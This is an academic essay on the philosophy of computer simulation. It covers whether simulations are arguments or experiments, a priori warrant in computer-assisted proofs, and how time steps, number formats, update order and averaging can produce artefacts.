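### Whether anyone goes through the argument

The practice thesis is harder to accept than the reconstruction thesis. A scientist who starts a program and leaves it running is not reasoning from premises to a conclusion, and Beisbart does not want to claim that the computer can think.

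Beisbart relies instead on the extended mind hypothesis, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. They imagine a man called Otto who keeps the address of the Museum of Modern Art in a notebook that he always carries, and they argue that the notebook entry is part of what he believes. Similarly, when a person multiplies 134 by 4.5 on a pocket calculator, the person and the calculator do the multiplying as a single system. Beisbart combines this with Ralph Wedgwood's theory that reasoning is a series of steps in which some mental states cause another because they make it rational. When the coffee program goes from 83.0 to 76.7 °C, the new value counts as a belief of the scientist and computer together, since the scientist could look it up and would endorse it. The step counts as reasoning because the program contains a rule that the scientist accepts.

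This defence depends on the extended mind hypothesis, which is controversial. It is also harder to maintain when the scientist is wrong about how the program works. If a typing error makes the coffee lose an eleventh of the gap at each step, the computer applies a rule that nobody accepts. Beisbart mentions such false beliefs as an unsolved problem, and they must be common about programs of many thousands of lines. He concedes that the thesis may hold only if we stretch the notion of reasoning a little.

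A different kind of doubt comes from psychology. *Learning through Simulation*, by Aronowitz and Lombrozo, discusses how people find answers by imagining a situation. Suppose a wide glass and a narrow glass of equal height are filled with water to the same level and tipped at the same rate. People often misjudge which spills first. If they close their eyes, hold out their hands as if gripping the glasses and tilt them until the imagined water spills, they often answer correctly that it is the wide one. Geometry gives the same answer. A half-full glass spills when the water surface runs from the rim to the opposite corner of the base, which happens at 45 degrees if the glass is as wide as it is tall, and at about 63 degrees if it is half as wide.

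Aronowitz and Lombrozo argue that the people who tilt their hands are neither observing nor inferring. Golfers get information about the ball from a real swing and about their own expectations from an imagined one. If the imagined balls keep landing to the left of the real ones, golfers can correct their expectations, but only because the two swings provide different information. Inference requires a person to take certain premises to support the conclusion, at least implicitly. People who tilt imaginary glasses cannot identify the premises, and may not even know whether the answer came from their sense of movement or from a mental picture. They can find out more by repeating the exercise with the glasses nearly full or nearly empty.

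Aronowitz and Lombrozo extend the account to scientific simulation with a case from Eran Tal. Physicists had tested the Bose-Hubbard model, a theory of particles moving on a lattice, in Munich in 2001 and in Zurich in 2004, and the Zurich results seemed to contradict it. Another group then simulated what the instruments should register if the model were true, and found that the Zurich results were what one would expect. The simulation did not supply any observations, since the physicists already had them. Aronowitz and Lombrozo argue that the physicists did not learn this by inference either, because if they could have inferred the theory's consequences, they would not have needed the simulation.

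That last step is not a sufficient objection to Beisbart, who holds that scientists use computers precisely because the inference is too long for a person. Imagined glasses also differ from a program, whose assumptions are written in its code. Beisbart sees no obstacle in principle to reading those assumptions off, whereas nobody can do that with a sense of movement. But a user who has never read the code, and cannot tell which of its assumptions produced a surprising result, is in much the same position as the person with the imaginary glasses, and also responds by changing one thing and trying again. So for many users the practice thesis looks false. This does not count against the reconstruction thesis, which requires only that the argument exist.

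### Simulations and thought experiments

Critics of Norton's view argue that a thought experiment contains something the matching argument leaves out. Tamar Gendler argues that one reconstruction of Galileo's falling-stones thought experiment loses much of the original's persuasive force, and she thinks mental pictures are essential to thought experiments. Rachel Cooper points out that thought experiments are often fun and easy, which arguments usually are not. Beisbart shares some of these doubts about thought experiments, but he thinks the doubts do not carry over to simulations, because a simulation's result does not simply come to mind.

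Thought experiments and simulations also suit different jobs. Galileo needed to assume only that one stone is heavier than the other, whereas a climate simulation needs a number for the temperature of every cell. A thought experiment is usually short enough to grasp as a whole, and Beisbart thinks this is why it can persuade people to change their basic concepts. Most simulations are too complicated for that. An unwelcome result is also easier to explain away in a simulation, because there are so many details one could change.

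But people are bad at following many interacting parts in their heads. In *The computational philosophy*, Mayo-Wilson and Zollman (2021) list six things that philosophers do with thought experiments, and argue that simulations are sometimes better at all of them except eliciting moral intuitions. These include exploring how a society would change and finding out which causes explain an outcome. For example, Kant claimed that if everybody broke promises when it was convenient, nobody would believe promises. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman point out that this claim is about a complex social system, which one can investigate with mathematics and evidence. Schelling's board supports their case, because few people who only imagined the moves would predict that such mild preferences produce separate blocks.

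### The four-colour theorem

Someone who calculates by hand that the premises of the coffee argument lead to 71.03 knows this a priori in the strict sense, since it is arithmetic. It is less clear whether someone who gets the number from a computer also knows it a priori. Philosophers have mostly discussed this question using an example from pure mathematics, where the premises contain no measurements, so any empirical element must come from the computer.

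The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof that reduced the problem to checking 1,834 configurations by computer. No person could do all the checks, and nobody has since found a proof that people can verify without a computer.

Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem had changed mathematics. In his view, anyone who accepts the theorem assumes that carefully written programs reliably give true results. He concluded that because this assumption is empirical, like the claim that a thermometer is reliable, our knowledge of the theorem is empirical too.

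Tyler Burge disagreed in a 1998 paper, using memory as his first example. Halfway through a long proof, a mathematician recalls having already proved a lemma and carries on. She does not add the premise "my memory is reliable" to the proof, and she need not test her memory before using it. Her reason for believing the lemma is still the proof she remembers. Burge calls this kind of support an entitlement, meaning a right to believe something without needing reasons for it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement*, the idea is attractive partly because it lets young children and animals have basic knowledge of the world. An entitlement lapses if there is good reason for doubt, for example if the mathematician learns that she has been confusing two lemmas.

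Burge thinks people also have a default entitlement to accept what others tell them. In special cases, he thinks, a source can pass on an a priori warrant intact, where a warrant is whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold. He counts Appel and Haken's computer as such a source. Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, defend this conclusion by arguing that the program did what Appel and Haken would have done by hand, only faster. At any moment Appel and Haken could in principle have said which configuration it was checking and how. They had to test the program, but on this view the tests showed only that the machine could do their reasoning for them, and were not premises of the proof.

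Duede and Davey show why the condition about the program matters by imagining that a neural network with an excellent record of sorting maps had approved all 1,834 cases. Because nobody could explain how the network reached its results, its approval would be strong inductive evidence and not a priori knowledge. If the network produced a full proof, however, a simple program could check it line by line, and the a priori warrant would come from the checker. In 2005, a proof checker verified a complete proof of the four-colour theorem.

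### From proofs to simulations

In 2014 Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms extended Burge's idea to simulation. A forecast is not a priori knowledge, since its starting values are measurements, but their claim concerns the computer's contribution. According to Alvarado (2020), in *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments*, they hold that trust in the output is not warranted even in part by evidence about the computer. In their view, a properly working computer passes on the warrant of the assumptions, as memory does in a proof. They admit that simulations are less uniform than mathematical proofs, and they add a comparison with experts, whom people reasonably trust without following every step of their thinking.

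Symons and Alvarado (2019), in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation*, reject this. They argue that trust in a simulation has to rest on empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theory. In his dissertation, Alvarado goes through the places where a simulation alters what it is supposed to pass on:

- Modellers replace the original equations by stepped ones, and choose the method partly for practical reasons such as computing time.
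- The hardware rounds numbers to fit its memory, and modellers add corrections for this.
- Programmers make mistakes. Alvarado cites a review by Jack Horner and Symons of studies from 1978 to 2018, which found errors in one or two of every hundred lines of code. Programmers often repair a fault by adding code that overrides it, and the addition may contain new faults.
- Modellers calibrate the simulation, which means that they adjust it to fit observations.

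Alvarado adds that having good reasons to trust the equations does not justify trusting the machine that solves them. If a neighbour known for his delusions explains Pythagoras's theorem, the theorem's proof does not make him a reliable source. Beisbart had argued in a later paper that a scientist may trust the output if she has sufficient reason to believe that the simulation works as intended. Alvarado replies that whether it does is what needs to be shown.

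Some of these points are stronger than others. Stepping and rounding change the content, but that alone does not make the warrant empirical. The bound of 1.05 degrees on the coffee program's error came from mathematics, without any measurement. The objection applies where nobody can derive a bound and modellers rely on past experience with similar programs, which is the usual case. Calibration brings in observations, but Barberousse and Vorms could reply that a calibrated value of $k$ is one more empirical assumption that the computer passes on. That reply fails when calibration hides a fault in the program, as when the value of $k$ makes up for a typing error. The fit to observations then depends on both the model and the fault, so a derivation from the model's equations alone would not reproduce it.

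The figures on coding errors are the most damaging because they meet Burge's own condition for losing an entitlement. If one line in a hundred contains an error, the user of a 100,000-line program should expect about a thousand errors, which is a reason for doubt even if most are harmless. A defender of Burge could reply that the same standard would rule out long proofs by hand, since mathematicians make mistakes too. But a reader can recheck a doubtful step in a proof, and other people usually do. The user of a large simulation has to get the equivalent assurance from tests, such as running the program on problems with known answers. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, likewise base trust in simulation results on the reliability of the process that produces them.

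## Whether running a simulation is an experiment

Suppose an astronomer uses a program that calculates the orbits of the planets from Newton's laws. She doubles the mass of Jupiter, runs the program for a simulated million years and checks what has happened to Mars. She has changed one factor, kept the others fixed and obtained a result that she could not have predicted. Scientists often call such runs "numerical experiments", and biologists speak of experiments "in silico". The run may supply new evidence about how planets behave if it is literally an experiment, but not if it is an argument from assumptions, because the evidence must then already be in the assumptions.

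### Two theses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two claims in this debate. The identity thesis holds that computer simulations are literally experiments. The dependence thesis holds that, if this were true, it would be a good reason to think that simulations can justify scientific beliefs. Stronger versions hold that it would be the best reason, or the only one.

A person can accept either thesis without the other. Someone might agree that the astronomer is experimenting on her computer but think her conclusions about Mars are justified for some other reason. Someone who accepts the strongest dependence thesis but rejects the identity thesis has no reason to trust any simulation.

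If the identity thesis means that simulation and experiment are the same method, it is false, because people did experiments long before they had computers. *Are computer simulations experiments?* (Beisbart, 2017) therefore discusses the weaker claim that every computer simulation includes an experiment.

### Norton and Suppe's argument

Stephen Norton (not the John Norton who wrote about idealisation) and Frederick Suppe defended both theses in a 2001 chapter on models of the atmosphere. They compared simulation to measuring with a probe. People can read a room's temperature off a column of mercury because the column's height corresponds to the temperature. Iseda (2013), in *シミュレーションの認識論に何ができるか* ("What can the epistemology of simulation do?"), describes the chain of correspondences for a simulation. It starts with a base model, an abstract description of the atmosphere. A coarser "lumped"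 model divides the air into layers and cells that a computer can handle, and the programmed computer carries out the lumped model. Norton and Suppe argued that if the right correspondences hold along the whole chain, a scientist who runs the program is using the computer to probe the atmosphere. Simulation would then be "just another form of experimentation" and would justify beliefs for the same reason that experiments do.

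The correspondence has to preserve behaviour. If the atmosphere goes from one state to another in an hour, the computer state that represents the first must lead to the one that represents the second. Several atmospheric states may correspond to the same computer state, so the computer need not represent every molecule.

The usual objection is that real simulations rarely meet this condition. Even the coffee program fails it, because its two-minute steps make the coffee cool slightly faster than Newton's law implies. Norton and Suppe allowed for false assumptions, such as an atmosphere made of separate layers, as long as scientists limit their claims to results that those assumptions do not distort. But then scientists need a way to tell which results those are, and the correspondence does not provide one.

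Winsberg (2003), in *Simulated Experiments*, adds that the argument begs the question by assuming that the computer mimics the target system, which is what scientists need to find out. In a comparison he borrows from Wittgenstein, a portrait could serve as your mirror while you happened to hold the same pose, but you would have to know your pose already to use it that way. Mercury in a thermometer, however, responds to the room's temperature. Winsberg also points out that scientists learn reliable things from simulations that fall far short of Norton and Suppe's conditions, so their trust in simulations must have another source.

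### The same stuff

Other philosophers think that experiments have an advantage over simulations. Francesco Guala and Mary Morgan argued that an experiment shares its material with its target, whereas a simulation shares only a form. When economists study bidding in a laboratory, for example, the bidders are people, like the buyers in a real market, while a simulated bidder is a rule for producing numbers. Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, calls this view the materiality thesis.

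Guala's reason, quoted in Jebeile's *Computer Simulation, Experiment, and Novelty* (2017), is that an experimenter can treat parts of the system as a black box. If researchers give a new drug to volunteers, the volunteers' livers break it down whether or not anyone understands how. A programmer has to know the chemistry before they can make a simulated liver do the same. On this view, the evidence in an experiment comes from the material itself.

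Parker (2009), in *Does matter really matter?*, replies that simulation studies are material experiments too, since the scientist acts on a physical computer and observes how it responds. She also denies that conclusions about a target are justified by its being made of the same material as the object studied. In both simulations and conventional experiments, the object studied must resemble the target in the respects that matter for the question.

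Suppose someone studies planetary orbits by rolling a stone marble around a shallow bowl. The marble and the Earth are both made of rock, but the pull towards the middle of the bowl grows with distance, so wide circuits take about as long as narrow ones. The Sun's pull weakens with distance, so planets farther out take longer to go round. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and takes 11.9 years. An astronomer's computer program contains no rock, but it gets this right because it uses the right law of gravity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a good simulation of the solar system may represent the orbits better than any experiment could.

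However, the program is better than the marble only because astronomers already knew the law of gravity. Parker accepts that scientists who know very little about a target may do best to experiment on something made of the same material. The shared material then partly makes up for not knowing which similarities matter.

Parke shows that even in a real experiment, shared material is not always what justifies inferences beyond the experiment. In 1988 Richard Lenski's group founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single cell and let them evolve in flasks. In three of them the mutation rate rose about a hundredfold within 10,000 generations, and researchers inferred that the same mechanism might operate in wild *E. coli* and in *Salmonella*. That inference relies on the bacteria being closely related. The group also found that average cell size in one population stayed level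 for 300 generations, grew by more than a quarter in the next 100, and then levelled off again. They suggested that similar processes might explain bursts of change in the fossil record. This inference depends on helpful mutations being rare and the environment being constant, and very little on what the organisms are made of.

Winsberg (2009), in *A tale of two methods*, concludes that simulations and experiments differ in the background knowledge researchers use to argue that one thing can stand in for another. An astronomer running a simulation relies on knowing the law of gravity, whereas an economist running an experiment relies on students in a laboratory bidding roughly as buyers do elsewhere. Arnold (2011), in *Tools for Evaluating the Consequences of Prior Knowledge, but no Experiments*, objects that if the two methods need different justifications, some deeper difference must explain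 why. He thinks the deeper difference is that only experiments can produce new empirical data.

### Surprise

Morgan also argued that models can only "surprise" economists, whereas experiments can also "confound" them. A model may produce an unexpected result, but economists can trace it back to what they put into the model. People in a laboratory may behave in a way that no existing theory explains.

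Parke objects that modellers do not know everything about their own models. They may have inherited the code or written it in a team, and even if they know every rule, they may not know what the rules will produce. One of her examples is Avida, a program in which self-copying "digital organisms" compete for computing resources. Researchers wanted a population that could not adapt, so they tested each new mutant in a separate environment and killed any that did better than before. The population kept adapting anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test environment's inputs and perform worse there. Parke also argues that a researcher's state of mind is a poor basis for distinguishing experiments from simulations, since the same study could then be an experiment for one person and a simulation for another.

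In *The argument from surprise* (2020), Adrian Currie repairs Morgan's argument by defining surprise without relying on psychology alone. An investigation can be productively surprising if its results can conflict with well-founded expectations about a wide range of subjects. Such conflicts can arise when scientists compare their ideas with new observations, as they typically do in experiments, or when they work out and combine different parts of what they already know, as they typically do in simulations.

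Mercury's orbit, an oval that slowly turns, shows why both matter. In the nineteenth century astronomers found that it turns faster than Newton's theory allows, by about 43 seconds of arc per century according to modern figures. They needed long calculations to work out what the theory implied and telescopes to discover that it was wrong. A program that contains only Newton's laws and the known planets will never produce the extra 43 seconds, however many times anyone runs it. Currie's version therefore keeps what was right in Morgan's argument without denying that Avida's programmers learned something. French and Murphy, in *The value of surprise in science*, extend the discussion to thought experiments and theoretical derivations, which also involve no new observations.

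### Simulation as measurement

Margaret Morrison challenged the distinction between simulation and experiment by looking at how physicists measure things. In particle physics and astrophysics, researchers record some signals, then put much of their effort into fitting them to theoretical models, varying parameters and comparing values. In Morrison's view, a simulation "functions like a piece of laboratory equipment", and simulating can be on a par with measuring. Morrison can answer the objection that simulating is only comparing values by arguing that it would also count against much of modern physics.

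She is right that measurements depend on models. The student who used a pendulum and the small-angle formula to measure gravity needs a better model to get the right value. But a measurement also depends on the thing measured. On the Moon, a one-metre pendulum released at 20 degrees takes about five seconds to swing back and forth, so the student would get a different value for gravity. A simulated pendulum with gravity set to its value on Earth takes about two seconds wherever the computer is. Arnold argues more generally that the model alone determines a simulation's outcome, while the target system helps to determine a measurement's.

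Simulations can contain measurements. An astronomer simulating the planets, for example, takes their starting positions from telescope observations. Beisbart accepts that the output contains empirical information from those observations, but he denies that the astronomer is observing the planets when she reads it.

Weather reanalysis is harder to classify. Historical weather records have gaps, so meteorologists run a modern forecasting model through past decades and correct it every few hours with observations from the time. Suppose the model gives 12 °C for one grid cell, with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a weather station there recorded 15 °C, with a typical error of 1 degree. If the errors are independent, the best way to combine the two values is to weight each by the inverse square of its error. This gives the station four times the weight of the model:

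$$\frac{1 \times 12 + 4 \times 15}{5} = 14.4\ \text{°C}.$$

Arnold proposes a test for such mixed methods. The result is a measurement if it describes the system the raw data came from, as it was when the data were collected, and if it changes when the data change. Calculating a metal's density from its weight and volume passes the test. So does magnetic resonance imaging, which involves heavy computation but shows the tissue that produced the signals. Calculating tomorrow's humidity from today's fails, because the result describes a later state.

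Reanalysis meets the condition about time, since it describes the same atmosphere at the same hour. How well it meets the other condition varies from place to place. In the example, one more degree on the thermometer raises the estimate by 0.8 degrees. If the thermometer had a typical error of 6 degrees, the same change would raise the estimate by only 0.1 degrees. In a cell over an empty ocean there may be no reading, and the estimate is then the model's forecast, which depends on observations only through earlier corrections and corrections elsewhere. A single reanalysis can therefore contain some values close to measurement and others close to simulation, although Arnold considers the line between the two fairly clear. Someone who checks a climate model against a reanalysis over an empty ocean is largely comparing one model with another.

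### What an experiment requires

Beisbart argues against the identity thesis by asking what a simulation would be an experiment on. People experiment on something only if they intervene on it and observe it in order to learn how it reacts. A potter who watches clay while shaping it is normally not experimenting, but would be if they did so to learn about a new sort of clay. In a simulation, the object of the experiment could be either the computer or the target system.

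Parker holds that the object of the experiment is the computer. Beisbart replies that an astronomer running a simulation reads a distance between Mars and the Sun on her screen and learns nothing about the electrical state of the processor. If she sends the job to a network that picks a machine at random, she may not even know which machine she supposedly experimented on. Parker is concerned that faulty hardware can spoil a result, but Beisbart points out that it can also spoil a saved file, and opening a file is not an experiment. He concedes that one could stretch the word "observe" to cover the astronomer's reading of her screen, so the dispute is partly about words.

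The dispute over the dependence thesis is more substantial, and Beisbart's argument is convincing. He imagines a mathematical genius who can carry out any algorithm in milliseconds and makes the same kinds of errors as a computer. Scientists could use her results for the same purposes as a simulation's, although she has not done an experiment. Clairaut's colleagues were close to a real case, since a computer doing their arithmetic would have supported the same prediction about Halley's comet. *Computer simulations as experiments* (Barberousse, Franceschelli and Imbert, 2008) likewise argues that simulations do not get their predictive power from running on a physical machine, and looks for the explanation in what the machine's symbols represent.

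The other option, that the astronomer is experimenting on the solar system, is hard to defend because she has not touched Jupiter and is not looking at it. Beisbart adds that a simulation's assumptions already imply its result, which he calls over-control. In the 1880s Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, a medium that physicists believed carried light. Their apparatus did not determine in advance what they would find. A simulation of the experiment would need an assumption about whether the Earth moves through an ether, and the result would follow from that assumption.

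Some experiments may also seem over-controlled. For example, engineers may know the equations that govern a fluid and do an experiment only because they cannot solve them. Beisbart answers that the experiment would go the same way if nobody knew the equations, whereas a simulation cannot run without them.

Arnold agrees that simulations cannot test fundamental hypotheses, meaning those that known facts and laws neither imply nor rule out. When Thomas Young passed light through two slits to show that it was a wave, no simulation could have replaced the experiment, because the programmer would first have had to choose between the wave and particle theories. Simulations can still provide new knowledge, as in Arnold's example of a 2010 study by Goumans and Kästner. They simulated how hydrogen atoms "tunnel" through energy barriers in outer space, a process too slow to measure at the low temperatures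 there, and found that it helps to form hydrogen molecules. Arnold calls this new knowledge but not new data, because it follows from quantum mechanics and some modelling assumptions. The evidence for it comes from earlier experiments that support quantum mechanics. He therefore thinks simulations can safely replace experiments only where scientists have a well-tested theory, as in quantum chemistry. He also warns that calling simulations experiments makes people underestimate how much simulations need to be checked against observations.

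Beisbart suggests that simulations resemble experiments because many of them model possible experiments. When the astronomer doubles Jupiter's mass in her simulation, she represents an intervention that nobody could carry out, and reading the result on her screen represents making an observation. If she only wants to know where Mars will be next year, she starts from the actual positions and masses and represents no intervention. It seems right that people are less tempted to call that run an experiment.

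### Simulations as instruments

Alvarado classes simulations as instruments, which people use for both calculations and experiments, rather than as mathematics or experiments themselves. One objection is that simulation involves too many skills, components and communities to be a mere tool, and is better described as a practice, like engineering or medicine. Alvarado replies that the telescope also involves many skills, components and communities, yet everyone counts it as an instrument.

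This view fits Alvarado's claim that good equations alone do not justify trusting the machine that solves them. Galileo's contemporaries needed reasons to trust his telescope as well as his astronomy. Alvarado requires sound theoretical principles, carefully prepared data and empirical support for the results. Beisbart could accept much of this, since he also compares computers to instruments that may fail.

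A simulation differs from a telescope in where its evidence comes from. A telescope takes in light from Jupiter while the astronomer is using it, but her program has only the numbers she types in. She can test the program by starting it from the planets' positions a century ago and checking whether it puts them where they are now. If it does, she has evidence from telescopes that the program works for the actual solar system. She has no such observations of a solar system with a Jupiter twice as heavy, so she has to rely on the law of gravity holding there too.

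## How the choice of formalism changes the result

An astronomer who trusts the law of gravity still has to write it in a form that a computer can run, which means choosing the length of the time steps and how the computer stores numbers. Modellers of other systems also have to decide whether to represent individuals or only averages, and in what order the individuals act. These choices make up the model's formalism, its mathematical or computational form. Modellers often choose a formalism for convenience, but it can produce results that look like discoveries about the target system.

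### Time steps

Biologists often use the logistic equation for a population that grows until it fills its habitat:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r\,x\,(1 - x).$$

Here $x$ is the population as a fraction of what the habitat can support, and $r$ is the growth rate when the population is small. The right-hand side is positive when $x$ is between 0 and 1 and negative when $x$ is above 1, so a population that starts above 0 moves towards 1 and settles there without overshooting.

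Euler's method, the recipe from the coffee example, turns the equation into

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + h\,r\,x\,(1 - x),$$

where $h$ is again the length of a step. The behaviour depends only on the product $hr$. The table follows a population that starts at a tenth of the habitat's capacity.

| Step | $hr$ = 1.5 | $hr$ = 2.3 | $hr$ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.235 | 0.307 | 0.370 |
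| 2 | 0.505 | 0.796 | 1.069 |
| 3 | 0.880 | 1.169 | 0.847 |
| 4 | 1.038 | 0.714 | 1.236 |
| 5 | 0.979 | 1.184 | 0.362 |
| 6 | 1.010 | 0.684 | 1.054 |
| 7 | 0.995 | 1.181 | 0.883 |
| 8 | 1.003 | 0.689 | 1.193 |

With $hr$ = 1.5 the population overshoots slightly and then settles at 1. With 2.3 it ends up alternating between about 0.69 and 1.18. With 3 it is chaotic, meaning that it never repeats itself and that small differences at the start grow quickly. If the population starts at 0.101 instead of 0.100, it is at 0.79 after eight steps instead of 1.19. The logistic equation has neither cycles nor chaos, so both come from the steps.

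The behaviour changes at $hr$ = 2 because a small gap $e$ between the population and 1 becomes about $(1 - hr)\,e$ at the next step. When $hr$ is between 1 and 2, the gap changes sign at every step but shrinks. When $hr$ is above 2, the gap still changes sign but grows, until the population reaches a cycle or becomes chaotic.

A modeller who did not know the exact solution could find the problem by halving $h$ a few times, since the cycles would disappear. But the same stepped formula could be right for an insect whose adults all breed in the same week of the year and then die. Such a population does change in steps, and its cycles might be real. So a modeller cannot tell from the arithmetic alone whether the cycles are an artefact.

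Halving the step is less helpful when the equations are chaotic. A standard example is the Lorenz system, three equations that give a very simplified description of a heated layer of fluid. According to *Computed chaos or numerical errors*, no computed chaotic solution of the Lorenz system is independent of the time step. However short the steps are, shortening them further eventually gives different numbers. Scientists who simulate chaotic systems therefore don't expect to get the state right at a particular late moment. They calculate averages over long runs instead, hoping the errors cancel out.

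### Binary numbers

Even the averages can be wrong. One simple rule doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops any whole part and repeats. For almost every starting value, the sequence is chaotic and spreads evenly between 0 and 1, so its long-run average is 0.5. This rule is closely related to the population with $hr$ = 3, because writing that population as $x = \tfrac{4}{3}\sin^2(\pi\theta)$ makes each step double $\theta$.

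Computers store numbers in binary, where doubling moves all the digits one place to the left. The number 0.6875 is 0.1011 in binary, and the sequence from there is 0.375, 0.75, 0.5, 0. Each step removes the leading digit after the point. Any starting value that is a multiple of 2⁻⁵³, as the output of many random-number generators is, reaches exactly 0 within 53 steps and stays there. The computed long-run average is therefore 0 instead of 0.5, although the computer has made no rounding errors. This happens because the computer can only store numbers with a finite binary expansion, and the chaotic sequences all start from numbers with an infinite one.

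A sequence that stops at 0 is easy to notice. Boghosian, Coveney and Wang (2019), in *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems on Digital Computers*, looked for less obvious errors by replacing the doubling with multiplication by other numbers. The exact averages for these rules are known. There are only about a billion 32-bit numbers between 0 and 1, so every computed sequence must eventually enter a repeating cycle. The team found all the cycles and the share of starting values that lead to each. From these they calculated the averages that a simulation would produce if it ran forever from infinitely many starts.

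For the powers of $x$ from 1 to 100, the errors reached about 14 per cent when the multiplier was 4/3, 7.5 per cent when it was 3/2 and 2.5 per cent when it was 5/4. With 3/2, the computer's version of the rule has only ten cycles, the longest taking 11,050 steps, whereas the true rule has cycles of every length from three upwards. Odd whole multipliers gave much smaller errors, though still about a hundred times larger than ordinary rounding would explain.

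Defenders of such simulations often appeal to the shadowing lemma, which states that, for certain chaotic systems, a computed sequence stays close to some true sequence. Boghosian and colleagues reply that this true sequence may be atypical. In the doubling example, the computed sequence is itself a true sequence, but one of the rare ones that end at 0. *Computation and the real world*, a talk abstract from Imperial College London, also describes shadowing theory as insufficient. The speaker had found that tiny disturbances can greatly change the long-run statistics of even highly idealised systems.

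Boghosian and colleagues also argue that storing more digits will not remove the problem. They are certainly right about doubling, where the value still reaches 0, only later. Their claim is less certain for fractional multipliers, because they did the calculation only for 32-bit numbers. Among the multipliers they tried, the errors tended to be smaller where the longest cycle was longer. Extra digits normally make cycles longer, so they might also reduce the errors. The team expects similar errors in simulations of turbulence and molecules, but did not test any.

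Number formats can also matter in models without chaos. Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009), in *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling*, note that on a standard computer 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 comes out slightly below zero. A program that removes simulated traders with negative balances would therefore remove one who starts with 0.6 units of money and spends 0.4 and then 0.2, although that trader should have exactly zero left and stay in the market.

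### The order of updating

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player scores higher by defecting, but both score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May put many players on a grid, where each plays against its immediate neighbours. The players have no memory, and each one either always cooperates or always defects. After each round, the highest scorer among a site's owner and its neighbours takes over the site.

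Nowak and May found that cooperators and defectors could coexist indefinitely in changing patterns. For some payoffs, the share of cooperators ended up the same whatever the starting arrangement. Other biologists took these results as evidence that living in a fixed territory favours cooperation.

In the original simulations, all the players updated at the same moment. Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), objected that natural societies seldom have a clock that makes everyone act together. They repeated one of the simulations on a 99-by-99 grid, with a single defector in the middle of a population of cooperators. Simultaneous updating produced the kaleidoscopic pattern again. When they instead updated at most one randomly chosen player at a time, everybody was defecting within about a hundred generations.

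The scores along a straight front between cooperators and defectors help to explain the difference. In Nowak and May's version, a cooperator gets one point from each cooperating neighbour and one from a game against itself. A defector gets more, say 1.9 points, from each cooperating neighbour, and all other games give nothing. A defector on the front touches three cooperators and scores 5.7, while a cooperator on the front scores 6. If everyone updates at once, the whole front row of defectors switches to cooperation, and the front moves forward and stays straight. If only one defector switches, the defectors on either side of it now touch four cooperators and score 7.6. No cooperator next to the convert scores more than 7, so the convert goes back to defecting when its turn comes.

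A defector at the corner of a block of defectors touches five cooperators and scores 9.5, while a cooperator surrounded by cooperators scores at most 9, so defection spreads from the corners. Cooperators can make up for these losses by advancing along straight fronts if all players update simultaneously, but not if they update one at a time.

Nowak and colleagues replied in 1994 that their essential results also hold when time is continuous, when players are scattered at random in two or three dimensions, and when the highest scorer does not always win. Both findings can be right if the outcome depends on the payoffs as well as the timing. For example, if a defector gets 1.4 points from each cooperator instead of 1.9, a defector at a corner scores only 7 and defection cannot spread from there. Huberman and Glance had therefore shown that one striking result depended on the timing, but not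 that cooperation on a grid always does.

They also tried an intermediate case, in which players update one at a time but act on out-of-date scores. The longer the delay, the more cooperation survived. This matters because real animals may well respond to what happened some time ago, for instance when the number of their offspring depends on past meals.

The right update order depends on the target system. *Effects of Space in 2× 2 Games* treats simultaneous updating as a model of populations with non-overlapping generations, such as insects that breed once and die, and one-at-a-time updating as a model of populations with overlapping generations. In some games, the choice reverses the effect of space. The snowdrift game is like the prisoner's dilemma, except that cooperating is the better reply to a defector, as when a driver stuck in the snow does better to shovel if the other driver won't.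 EvoLudo's *Cooperation in structured populations* describes a version in which each player cooperates with a certain probability. A grid makes these players more cooperative if they update one at a time and less cooperative if they update together. In one EvoLudo example with simultaneous updating, cooperation averages roughly 10 per cent on the grid, compared with 30 per cent in a population where anyone can meet anyone.

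### Individuals and averages

Modellers who are interested only in totals often leave out the individuals and write an equation for the average. Durrett and Levin (1994), in *The Importance of Being Discrete (and Spatial)*, compared four ways to model a population spread over an area:

- averaged ("mean field") equations, in which everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else;
- patch models, which put discrete individuals into groups but give the groups no positions;
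- reaction-diffusion equations, which spread the population over space like a fluid;
- interacting particle systems, which give each discrete individual a position.

Durrett and Levin found one case in which all four kinds of model agreed, one in which the spatial models differed from the non-spatial ones, and one in which the models with discrete individuals differed from the differential equations. Adding space to an averaged equation is therefore not always enough, because the equation treats the population as a fluid that can be spread arbitrarily thin, whereas a population of animals cannot fall below one animal without dying out.

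Durrett (1999), in *Stochastic Spatial Models*, gives a simple example, the contact process, which one can think of as a plant spreading over a grid. Each plant dies at a rate $\delta$ and produces seeds at a rate of 1. A seed that lands on an empty site grows, and a seed that lands on an occupied site is lost. If the sites were independent of each other, the occupied fraction $u$ would follow

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -\delta u + u(1 - u) = u\,(1 - \delta - u).$$

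This is the logistic equation again, except that the population settles at $1 - \delta$ instead of 1. The plant survives for any death rate below 1. With a death rate of 0.7, it ends up covering 30 per cent of the sites.

If seeds can land only on the four neighbouring sites, the plant survives only when the death rate is below about 0.607. At a death rate of 0.7 it dies out, because plants grow in clumps and more of their seeds fall on occupied ground than the average density would suggest. The averaged equation leaves out the clumps, so it wrongly predicts that the plant survives at this rate.

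Durrett cites a theorem that, as seeds travel farther, both the critical death rate and the density approach the values from the averaged equation. One can therefore choose between the two formalisms by measuring how far seeds travel. Durrett considers averaged equations fine for influenza in a town, where people have contacts all over town, but not for rabies, which moves across the countryside as a front.

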